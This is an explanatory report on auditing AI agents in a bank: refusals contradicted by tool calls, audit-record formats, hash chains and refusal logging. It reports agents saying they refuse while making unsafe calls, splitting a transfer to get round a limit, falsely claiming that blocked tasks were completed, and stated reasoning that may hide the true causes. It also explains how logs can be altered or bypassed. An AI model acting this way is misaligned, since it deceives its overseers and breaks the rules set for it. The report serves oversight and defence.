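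These figures compare separate runs, so they don't show a model contradicting itself within one conversation. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. A bank that tests its assistant in a chat window shouldn't assume it will refuse the same requests once it has tools. Testing only one wording is also risky. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) found no unsafe results from three Qwen3 models without tools. With tools, the smallest model still looked safe when requests were worded neutrally, but it made unsafe calls under all five other phrasings.

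In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages and 296 harmful requests that each included a page address. When a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The share was 46.6% for Mistral Nemo and zero for Mistral 7B, which made only 23 calls. Because the refusal and the call came in the same turn, the refusal is harder to explain as second thoughts after reading the page. But fetching a public page does little harm by itself, so these calls are less serious than filing a loan application.

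Both teams then looked for the internal signal behind refusals. A model computes numbers called activations as it processes text, and certain patterns in them are associated with refusing. Gupta and colleagues found that this signal was weaker in four of their five models when tools were present. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

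Unsafe calls were easier to predict than to prevent. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, this prevented only 13% of Llama's unsafe calls and 24% of Qwen3's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, although Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most successful cases, the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call.

Nawal and colleagues had similarly uneven results. Altering the refusal signal changed how often four of their seven models called the tool, with effects ranging from a drop of 71.4 points in Mistral Nemo to a rise of 11.9 points in Qwen2.5. They also trained the models on written refusals that contained no tool calls. In three models, this reduced calls on harmful requests by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points while leaving legitimate tool use almost intact. The other four became less likely or less able to use the tool even for legitimate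 requests, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. This was a pilot with one training run per model.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The eight open models it tested refused harmful requests 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points less often when told to act through tools than when told to answer in prose. Part of the drop appeared when the prompt listed the tools but still asked for a written answer. The models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but a request had to register as more harmful before the models would refuse it.

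Refusing in text and withholding a tool call are only loosely connected. The strength of the connection varies so much between models that a bank would have to measure it for the model it uses.

### Newer models

The providers of the models in *Mind the GAP* have since released newer ones, and most of the open models above are small. The broadest later test, *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), gave 30 models unethical workplace requests in five languages, together with 21 general-purpose tools. Of the calls that could change something and had real arguments, 8.57% were harmful calls made while the model refused or objected in text. When the researchers replayed those calls in a simulated company, 69% changed its files or records.

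The 8.57% figure is uncertain because another model did the labelling. One author also labelled 83 cases, and by those labels, a third of the contradictions the labelling model flagged were wrong, and it missed some others. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 24%.

The rate again depended on the model. It was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and about 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls, so they could not contradict themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a control test, which shows that it was able to use the tools. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that newer models no longer have the problem described in *Mind the GAP*, because the requests in *Lumen-bench* were plainly wrong and used no jailbreaks, whereas *Mind the GAP* used several.

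*SEAM* (2026) tested still newer models as agents that operate a computer through its screens. On harmful tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, and in 90.3% of runs it stopped and named the risk. GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low reasoning effort and 0.2% at high effort. But at high effort it failed to finish 94.7% of the harmful tasks and 74.7% of the harmless ones, mostly because it looped until it ran out of steps. *SEAM* therefore does not treat the lower rate of harmful actions as evidence of greater safety.

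*SEAM* classifies how runs end but doesn't compare the agent's words with its actions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tool use also weakens refusals in models that handle images, including proprietary ones, but it too compares runs that use tools with runs that don't. Most direct evidence of a refusal and a harmful call in the same run still comes from older or smaller models.

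### Keeping text and calls together

Before the bank shows its supervisor the 60 refusals from the mixed month, it has to check that none of them came with a call to `submit_application`. The opposite error is also possible. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed models reporting that they had completed a task that a control had blocked, so a customer could leave the chat wrongly believing that the bank had her application.

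Tool calls logged without the conversation are just as hard to interpret. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that capped transfers at $1,000 and prohibited customers from splitting larger ones. A model asked to move $2,000 refused and cited the limit when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had them. Each transfer was within the limit, so a reviewer would need the original request to be sure the model had broken the rule against splitting.

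A tool log can also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it was. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral 7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But when it didn't call the tool, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time. In *Lumen-bench*, by contrast, a model asked to delete evidence of a data breach used a tool to report the matter to the compliance department. A simple count of tool calls would not distinguish that report from the deletion.

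The bank therefore needs to log text and calls together and link them. The runtime and the gateway are the obvious places to do this, since both handle the whole reply. Each entry in the tool log needs an identifier that leads back to the request. The result of each call should be linked to the same request, because the loan system might file an application after one reply while a control blocks an application after an identical reply.

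The log should also preserve the order of events and the text of every turn. If the bank keeps only the final reply, a reviewer can't tell whether the model refused before it looked up a customer's record, in the same turn as the lookup, or after a control had denied the call. For the same reason, any automatic labelling of refusals has to use the tool calls as well as the text.

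## What should a record of agent actions contain?

Once the bank has linked each tool call to the conversation that led to it, a reviewer can find the entries that belong together. Whether those entries settle a complaint depends on what the bank recorded in them. An entry for the customer's car loan could accurately read "submit_application, success, 10:43" and still omit the amount, who asked for the loan, which lending rules applied and whether a loan officer agreed.

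Researchers and engineers published several proposals for fuller records in 2026. Nearly all of them record the time, the agent and the type of action, and include some protection against later changes. They differ on how much a record should contain about the person behind the request, and whether it should keep a tool's arguments in full or only a fingerprint.

### Five questions for an auditor

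*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives five dimensions from what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict. The auditor must identify an action and its context, decide whether the action complied with a particular rule, and name whoever was responsible, all from records they can trust. The table lists one measure for each dimension.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | One measure |
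|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Record fidelity: the average share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that the log contains |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of a run's phases that appear in the log |
| Policy checkability | Can we tell whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the log |
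| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digital signatures) |

Coverage is a simpler measure than record fidelity: it is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Suppose the lending assistant files ten applications and the log has an entry for each, so its coverage is 100%. If it takes five fields to reconstruct an application, and each entry has only two of them, the tool's name and the time, the log's fidelity is 40%.

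Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around an action. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both steps, but it doesn't show that a control blocked the agent's first email or that a person approved the agent's rewritten version. Without those phases, an auditor can't tell a routine email from a successful attempt to get around the control. The auditor also can't tell whether a missing phase never happened or just wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

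The framework scores logs for coverage and fidelity based on "policy-relevant actions", such as tool calls, database queries and approvals. By convention, a run with none of these scores 100% on both measures, so an empty log would get a perfect score even if the assistant had declined a request in words. The bank can avoid this by treating every request and its outcome as policy-relevant, because the framework lets each organisation decide which steps count.

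Each organisation also has to set its own pass mark for each measure, and the paper gives no guidance on how high to set it. Nian and colleagues have not yet applied all five dimensions to a single deployed system. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a score.

### What one missing field can do

The paper's Proposition 1 shows why an organisation can't make up for a missing field by logging more events. Suppose the bank requires a loan officer to approve any application over €10,000 before the assistant files it. An auditor who checks the log against this rule can find that the application complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell (written as ⊥ in the paper).

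Let F be the set of fields that the rule depends on. Here, F contains the tool's name, the amount, the approval, and the times of the approval and the filing. Proposition 1 states that the result is ⊥ if any field in F is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule. The proof is that deciding the rule requires every field in F, and combining the entries can't supply a field that none of them contains.

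Suppose loan officers approve applications on a separate web page that writes nothing to the log. The bank could keep every prompt, reply and tool call, half a million entries a month, and still be unable to show whether an officer approved the €12,000 car loan. If the approval page recorded who approved which application and when, the auditor could check every large loan filed from then on.

The proposition is slightly too strong, because an auditor can decide some cases without the approval field. An application for €5,000, for example, complies with the rule whether or not anyone approved it. If the loan system is set up to reject large applications without an approval code, an auditor could also infer that every large application on file had one, but only by assuming that the control worked, which is often what the auditor has come to check.

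The proposition covers only structural rules, which a program can check against fields. Nian and colleagues contrast these with rules such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. Nobody can reduce that ban to a short list of fields, because a detail that is harmless in one conversation may identify someone in another. An auditor would have to read the text, so the bank would have to keep it.

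### Indirect evidence about existing systems

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier proposals, from safety benchmarks to audit frameworks, and judged that none covered all five dimensions. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. Nian and colleagues did not directly measure how often real systems fall short.

They also scanned six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, using Agent Audit, their own tool for analysing source code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which Agent Audit rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, since nobody can trust the action records of a system that accepts unchecked input.

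This is weak evidence about audit trails, because a tool can accept dangerous arguments and still log them accurately, or be secure and log nothing. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers used a later version of the scanner on another project, the personal assistant OpenClaw, it classified 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plug-ins. The scans also covered only open-source code, so they don't show what banks and hospitals log internally.

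The paper's recovery experiments cover a different case, in which the logs are gone. Its method, implicit execution tracing, hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the right key can later scan the finished text for these signals and estimate which agent wrote each part. In tests on groups of four to six agents that passed work to each other in chains, stars and trees, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The overlap between the recovered and true sections was 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

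Attribution scores fell sharply when the researchers removed all agent identifiers, to between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods. With four to six agents, a random guess would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the figure is simple accuracy, the method did no better than guessing. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests a stricter measure, but an auditor would still usually fail to identify the agent.

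Even at its best, the method would help the bank very little. It works only if someone embedded the signals when the agents wrote the text, and the tests did not include an attacker trying to remove them. It could suggest which of several agents drafted a letter, but not whether an officer approved a loan or what the loan system filed. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery can't check policies or repair altered records, and they don't offer it as a substitute for good logging. They built all the tools behind these results, so independent tests would be useful.

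### Three proposed formats

The audit trail from the first section, by Ojewale and colleagues, has a short list of core fields that each sector can extend. Two other proposals were written specifically for agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log with one record for each event. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed transcript of a whole session.

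| Content | Ojewale and colleagues | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | An `actor` for each event | No field for the user; a pseudonym for staff who override the agent | Messages marked "user", with no field for who the user is |
| Agent and model | Model and deployment identifiers | Agent and its version; model optional | Model and its provider |
| User's words | A fingerprint or redacted summary, with a pointer to a fuller log | Optional fingerprint | Full text |
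| Tool arguments | No field of their own; a general `details` field | Fingerprint | Full arguments |
| Approval | Owner, rationale, scope and conditions | Decision and escalation records | No field of its own; a general system event |
| Result | No field of its own; a general `details` field | One of five outcomes and a fingerprint of the tool's response | Full output, with an optional status |
| Model's reasoning | No field | Optional fingerprint | Text, which the provider may have encrypted |
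| Protection | Hash chain, optional signature | Hash chain, optional signature | Optional signature over the session |

Ojewale and colleagues give the fullest account of approvals. An approval event names the person who made the decision and can limit the approval to certain countries or groups of users. But most events in their schema record stages in a model's life, such as the start of training or the completion of a deployment. Nian and colleagues point out that the schema doesn't specify events for an agent's tool calls, retries or delegation to other agents. The bank could use the schema to show who approved the lending assistant for use, but would have to extend it to show who approved a particular loan.

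Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect privacy. This leaves out important details, as the draft's example shows. Its six records cover the start of a session, a sanctions check and its result, the decision to approve a £500 payment, the payment itself and the end of the session. The amount appears in a field for estimated costs, but the records name neither the payer nor the recipient. An auditor would have to use the record's identifier to find those details in another system, which the draft allows.

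Birkholz and colleagues' draft format records nearly everything, so an auditor could read the whole exchange. The record may also contain passwords, customer data and anything else that passed through a prompt or a tool, so the draft recommends that implementers provide ways to redact it. Because the format originated in coding tools, it has detailed fields for files and lines of code but none for a customer or a loan officer. Implementers can add fields, but two organisations might then record the same approval in different ways.

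None of these formats is a standard. Ojewale and colleagues' schema comes from a research paper, and their open-source library implements only part of the design. The other two are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless someone replaces it, and submission doesn't imply endorsement. Sharif intends *Agent Audit Trail* for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the draft listed no publication stream when the first version appeared in March 2026. Birkholz and colleagues' draft went before an IETF meeting, with slides describing the lack of an IETF standard for such records. A second version followed in August.

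Both drafts include tables that match their fields to laws and other standards, but a bank shouldn't rely on them. Sharif places the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 12, for example, while Birkholz and colleagues place it in Article 19. They also disagree about the subject of the standard ISO/IEC 24970.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are a fourth option for teams that already collect traces, but a bank would have to add most of what distinguishes an audit record from a debugging trace.

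### One complete record

The following record for the car loan borrows from all three formats. It assumes that the bank requires an officer's approval above €10,000.

```json
{
  "record_id": "r-7731",
  "request_id": "req-5520",
  "recorded_by": "audit-service",
  "person": {
    "customer_id": "C-48213",
    "channel": "app"
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "lending-assistant",
    "version": "3.4.1"
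  },
  "authority": {
    "grant_id": "g-1906",
    "on_behalf_of": "C-48213",
    "allowed": ["look_up_customer", "submit_application"],
    "expires": "2026-11-12T11:30:00Z"
  },
  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
  "instructions": "lending-prompt-58",
  "policy": "lending-policy-12",
  "proposed": {
    "call_id": "call_0193",
    "tool": "submit_application",
    "arguments": {
      "customer_id": "C-48213",
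      "amount_eur": 12000,
      "term_months": 48,
      "purpose": "car"
    },
    "at": "2026-11-12T10:42:07Z"
  },
  "approval": {
    "decision": "approved",
    "by": "officer-217",
    "call_id": "call_0193",
    "at": "2026-11-12T10:43:51Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "outcome": "carried_out",
    "application_no": "L-90412",
    "amount_eur": 12000,
    "term_months": 48,
    "at": "2026-11-12T10:43:52Z"
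  },
  "prev_hash": "b27c...",
  "signature": "9k2P..."
}
```

**Link to the request.** The `request_id` links the record to the customer's message and the assistant's reply, which the bank stores separately under tighter access controls. The bank should assign this ID when the message arrives, before the model sees it, so that every request has one even if no tool call follows. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes passing such an identifier along with the request. The user's software, the agent and each outside service would keep their own records, which an auditor could join afterwards. Web software already has a common format for passing trace identifiers between programs, but the draft notes that this format would need extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation.

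**Person and agent.** The `person` field lets the bank match the record to a complaint. If a branch employee had typed the request, the field would need the employee's identifier as well as the customer's. The `agent` field identifies which assistant made the call, since a bank may run several with access to the same loan tool. The assistant's version number also lets investigators check whether a run of mistakes began with a software update.

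**Recorder.** An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that such a log can be useful for monitoring but isn't enough by itself to convince an outsider. In our example, a separate audit service writes the record, and the `recorded_by` field identifies that service.

**Delegated authority.** The loan tool may accept a call because the assistant has a valid password, but this doesn't show that the customer wanted a loan. The `authority` field records whom the assistant was acting for, what it was allowed to do, and when that permission ended. Here it was allowed to look up the customer's record and file an application, but not to call `send_letter`. Sharif's optional `authorization` field records only the method of access, such as a type of digital key.

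**Model, instructions and policy.** The bank should copy the model's name from the reply rather than from its own settings, because the provider may have sent the request to a fallback model. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts and tool descriptions too, since changing either can alter an agent's behaviour as much as changing the model can. The auditor needs the policy version to know which rules to apply. If the bank raises its approval threshold to €15,000 next year, an auditor will still have to judge this loan by the old threshold.

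**Arguments and result.** The record contains the amount and term twice, once as the model proposed them and once as the loan system filed them. An auditor can compare the proposed values with the customer's message to catch a mistake by the model, and with the filed values to catch a change by the loan system. Fingerprints would confirm that a surviving copy of the arguments is genuine, but they wouldn't help an auditor who has no copy. They also wouldn't fully hide the arguments, because someone who knows the customer's number could try every plausible amount, term and purpose until the fingerprint matches.

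The `outcome` should come from a fixed list so that the bank can count how often each one occurs. Sharif's list has "denied" for an action that a control blocks, but no value for a request that the model itself refuses.

The **approval** field names the officer and the exact call she approved. If the model later proposes a different amount, the new call will have a new identifier, so the old approval won't cover it. For a loan below the threshold, the bank should write "not required" instead of leaving the field out. Otherwise, an auditor couldn't tell whether the loan needed no approval or someone failed to record the approval.

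**Times.** A rule about prior approval depends on the order of events, so the record needs separate times for the proposal, the approval and the filing. In this case, the approval came one second before the filing. If the approval page's clock were two seconds slow, an approval given one second after the filing would also be recorded as one second before it. Sharif requires synchronised clocks and an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds.

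The bank can't finish this record until the loan system replies, and a crash before then could leave a filed application with no record. The bank should therefore also write a shorter entry before the call runs, as Sharif requires for high-risk systems that move money or change outside data.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

The `prev_hash` field protects the record from later changes. In Sharif's draft, the recorder first puts the previous record into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then applies SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into a string of 64 characters. Even a small change to the text produces a different string. The rule is:

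prev_hash of record N = SHA-256(canonical form of record N − 1)

Suppose the trail for the car loan consists of three records. The fingerprints here are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Content | `prev_hash` | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for €12,000 over four years | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Officer 217 approves €12,000 over 48 months | 3f9a | b27c |
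| 3 | The loan system files application L-90412 | b27c | 81de |

Someone later changes the approval in record 2 to €20,000. When an auditor recalculates the fingerprint of record 2, the result is 5e04, but record 3 still contains b27c. The mismatch shows that something has changed and the auditor should start with record 2. Deleting record 2 would also break the chain, because record 3 would refer to a fingerprint that no remaining record produces.

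A hash chain by itself doesn't stop a person who controls the whole log from altering it. They could replace b27c with 5e04 in record 3 and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain would look intact. They could also change or delete record 3 without breaking the chain, since no later record depends on it. Ojewale and colleagues say an auditor can replay the chain to check that nobody has truncated the log, but replaying the chain can't reveal records missing from the end unless the auditor has something else to compare the log with.

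The usual solution is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the log's owner can't change it. If the bank's external auditor receives 81de on the evening of 12 November, any later change to the three records will produce a different final fingerprint. Sharif proposes a similar fingerprint for each session and recommends that someone other than the agent's operator control a second, append-only copy of the log.

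Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote a record. The audit service signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider who gains access to the log but not the key can't forge a new record. A bank that controls the key can still forge one, so a dispute with a customer may require an independent timestamp or a copy held elsewhere.

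Signatures also don't guarantee that a record is true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can detect a change made before the signing. A bank that signs last year's logs today therefore protects them only against later changes. If the audit service received the wrong officer's name from the approval page, it would validly sign a false record.

Tamper evidence can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased, because deleting a record breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original fingerprint but not the content, so an auditor can accept the gap and continue checking. However, an employee could replace an embarrassing record in the same way and cite a privacy request that nobody made, so the bank would also need to keep evidence of each erasure request.

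### Can a model's reasoning explain its actions?

The sample record doesn't include the model's reasons for filing the application. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and storing that text as the explanation seems natural. If the assistant wrote "The customer wants four years, so the term is 48 months", an investigator could compare that sentence with the customer's message and the tool's arguments and find that all three match.

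This agreement doesn't prove that the sentence describes what caused the model to choose 48 months. In the second version of their draft, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning might differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. The problem is more serious when the model makes a judgement. Suppose the assistant turns away a customer and its reasoning mentions her irregular income. The model may also have responded to her name, her neighbourhood or the language she wrote in, without mentioning any of them. The text would show what the model wrote, but it would be only weak evidence of why the assistant turned her away.

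The bank may not be able to read the agent's reasoning, because some providers encrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues note that an audit then depends on the provider's cooperation. Sharif's draft keeps only a fingerprint of the reasoning, which is useful only if someone stores the text elsewhere.

Sharif's draft also has optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. For the £500 payment, these are 0.97 and 2. The draft doesn't specify how to calculate either number, so an auditor shouldn't read 0.97 as a 97% chance that the payment was correct.

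The reasoning can still be a useful lead. Without it, Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't have known that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised an attempt to manipulate it before requesting the production credentials. Birkholz and colleagues list inconsistencies between reasoning and actions among the anomalies their records should help people detect.

A better way to test a stated reason is to change the facts and run the request again. If the assistant says it turned the customer away because of her irregular income, the bank can give the same model the same conversation with a regular income, and then with only her name or language changed. It would need to run each version several times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently. This wouldn't prove what happened in the original run, but a refusal that disappears when only the name changes would be much stronger evidence of discrimination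 than any explanation the model wrote. The bank can run this test only if it recorded the full conversation, the instructions, the tool results and the model version, and if the provider still offers that model.

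## How can refused and blocked attempts be recorded?

The most reliable way to record refusals is to log every request in two steps. The bank writes a numbered entry when a customer's message arrives and, when the request ends, a second entry that gives the outcome and refers to the first. If the assistant refuses, crashes or never replies, the first entry still exists, and an auditor can search for requests that have no second entry.

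The bank's software has to write the first log entry for a request before any safety check runs. Otherwise it could log only the requests that pass the check, and the log would still look complete.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) develops this idea into a format. It is one author's Internet-Draft, with no more official standing than Sharif's, and it covers systems that generate content, such as image generators, but not agents. A bank could adapt its counting rule to agents.

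### Four kinds of entry

Every entry in Kamimura's format has a type, a unique identifier, a timestamp and the name of the system that wrote it. The other fields depend on the type.

| Type | When the system writes it | Other required fields | Some optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrives, before any safety evaluation | Fingerprint of the prompt, type of input | Session, pseudonym of the requester, model, policy |
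| DENY | The system refuses | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Risk category, risk score, reason, human involvement |
| GENERATE | The system produces content | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Fingerprint of the output |
| ERROR | The system fails | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Error code and message |

For the customer who wanted to state his income as €52,000, the bank would write two entries, shown here with shortened identifiers:

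```json
[
  {
    "event-type": "ATTEMPT",
    "event-id": "a-0417",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:05:10Z",
    "issuer": "urn:example:lending-assistant",
    "prompt-hash": "sha256:6c1e...",
    "input-type": "text",
    "policy-id": "lending-policy-12"
  },
  {
    "event-type": "DENY",
    "event-id": "d-0982",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:05:13Z",
    "issuer": "urn:example:lending-assistant",
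    "attempt-id": "a-0417",
    "risk-category": "false_statement",
    "refusal-reason": "Stated income conflicts with payslip"
  }
]
```

DENY is recorded both when a model declines and when a filter stops it. To distinguish the two, the bank would have to add a field, which the format allows. The `human-override` field is true whenever a human reviewer was involved, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the reviewer confirmed or overturned the refusal.

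### Counting 1,000 attempts

Kamimura's completeness rule requires every registered ATTEMPT to have exactly one outcome:

number of ATTEMPTs = number of DENYs + number of GENERATEs + number of ERRORs

Recall the three months in which the lending assistant received 1,000 requests and the tool log always had entries for 900 of them. If the assistant carried out all 900, the new log would look like this:

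| Month | ATTEMPT | GENERATE | DENY | ERROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Uneven | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

An auditor can now tell the months apart. The auditor would also need the language of each request to find out that most refusals in the uneven month went to French speakers, so the bank would have to add a field for that too.

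The next table shows what happens to the mixed month when something goes wrong with the log.

| Change to the log | ATTEMPTs | Outcomes | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | Everything matches |
| Ten DENYs are missing | 1,000 | 990 | Ten attempts without an outcome |
| One attempt has two outcomes and another has none | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal totals, but two attempts that break the rule |
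| Someone deletes ten refused attempts and their DENYs | 990 | 990 | Nothing |
| The assistant never logs ten refused requests | 990 | 990 | Nothing |

The third row shows why an auditor has to match identifiers as well as compare totals. A missing outcome doesn't prove misconduct, since the request may still be waiting for a human reviewer, so Kamimura advises organisations to document how long outcomes normally take.

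### How an outside log reveals a deleted pair

If someone deletes an attempt together with its outcome, the remaining attempts and outcomes still match. A hash chain would reveal the gap unless the same person recalculated the chain, so the auditor needs a copy of the log that the bank doesn't control.

Kamimura relies on the SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) standard, which the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares it to using a notary. An organisation signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Browsers and certificate authorities already use the same principle to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

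The receipt lets anyone check that an entry is in the log without downloading the log. In the standard's example, a receipt from a log of eight entries contains three hashes. A verifier combines the entry's own hash with those three, one after another, and checks that the result matches the service's signed fingerprint of the whole log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a receipt from a log of 2,000 entries contains at most 11.

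In the mixed month, the bank registers 1,000 attempts and 1,000 outcomes. Someone later deletes ten refused attempts and their DENY outcomes from the bank's database. The remaining 1,980 entries still balance and all have valid receipts, so an auditor who checks only the bank's records will find nothing wrong. An auditor who replays the service's log will find 2,000 entries and can list the 20 the bank no longer has. If the service keeps only a hash of each entry, the auditor will learn that 20 are missing but not what they contained.

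The protection starts only when entries are registered. Kamimura suggests registering them once a day for a basic deployment, which leaves hours in which someone could delete a pair without a trace. The suggested interval is minutes for regulated organisations and seconds for the most demanding ones.

Registering entries promptly also helps with a weakness in the rule that the ATTEMPT must come before the safety check. The bank's own software sets the timestamps, so it could run the check first and then write an ATTEMPT with an earlier time. If the service received the ATTEMPT several seconds before the DENY, an auditor at least knows that the bank didn't write both entries at the end. This still doesn't prove that the ATTEMPT came before the check.

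The auditor also has to trust the service to some extent. A dishonest service could collude with the bank or show different logs to different people. Registering with several services, or having auditors compare the logs they each received, makes this harder. The service won't check the completeness rule, so someone has to run that check regularly.

### Requests that nobody logged

An outside log can't reveal a request that was never entered in it. In the SCITT standard, Birkholz and colleagues warn that organisations can register some statements and withhold others. Kamimura concedes that the format can't detect a system that bypasses logging. Special hardware can help prove which program was running, but it doesn't prove that the program logged every request.

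The bank can reduce this risk with evidence from outside the log. If the app shows customers a reference number for every request, a customer whose number is missing from the log has evidence of an omission. An independent count of requests from the chat interface or the gateway would also help, provided the same fault doesn't affect both the count and the log.

An auditor can also send test requests that the assistant should refuse and check that each one appears in the log. Suppose the bank's software omits 5% of refused requests at random. The chance that 60 test requests all appear is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. The test would miss omissions if the bank could recognise the auditor's requests and made sure to log them.

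### Would such a log have helped with Grok?

An incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, motivated Kamimura's draft. According to the draft, Grok generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check whether Grok had refused any requests.

News reports and outside research support much of this account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images, drawn from 4.6 million, as sexualised. Its definition included people in swimwear, and it did not analyse the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images were made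 without consent.

The provider's position was less consistent than Kamimura suggests. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted from Grok's own account. But by mid-January, Musk had written that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" when asked for images (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and X had announced new restrictions.

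Reuters then tested Grok from the outside. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or nearly the same requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't directly disprove Musk's statement about illegal images.

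A log like Kamimura's would have let a regulator compare Musk's statement with the number of recorded refusals and look up the reporters' requests. It would have been less useful for measuring the harm, because a GENERATE entry contains at most a fingerprint of the image. The images were public, so the Center for Countering Digital Hate could count them without a log. A bank's refusals are private, so the case for logging them is stronger than it was for Grok.

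AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued Musk's businesses on 23 November, alleging that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok.

Kamimura's claims have become more modest. An early revision replaced the term "Negative Proof" with ["Verifiable Refusal Record"], and version 04, from October 2026, no longer says that an early ATTEMPT "prevents" selective logging, only that a missing outcome is detectable among registered attempts. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence. VeritasChain, Kamimura's organisation, has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft.

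### Adapting the rule to agents

An image generator usually receives one prompt and either returns an image or doesn't. A request to the lending assistant can lead to several tool calls with different outcomes, so the bank needs to count at two levels:

requests received = carried out + partly carried out + refused + blocked + failed + abandoned

calls proposed = executed + blocked + failed

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for a €12,000 loan and a letter telling her landlord that the bank has already approved it. The assistant looks up her record, tries to file the application without a repayment term, corrects the mistake, and declines to write the letter.

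| Entry | Linked to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Request `req-5601` | The customer's message | Partly carried out |
| `look_up_customer` | `req-5601` | Executed |
| `submit_application`, no term | `req-5601` | Failed |
| `submit_application`, 48 months | `req-5601`, as a retry of the failed call | Executed |

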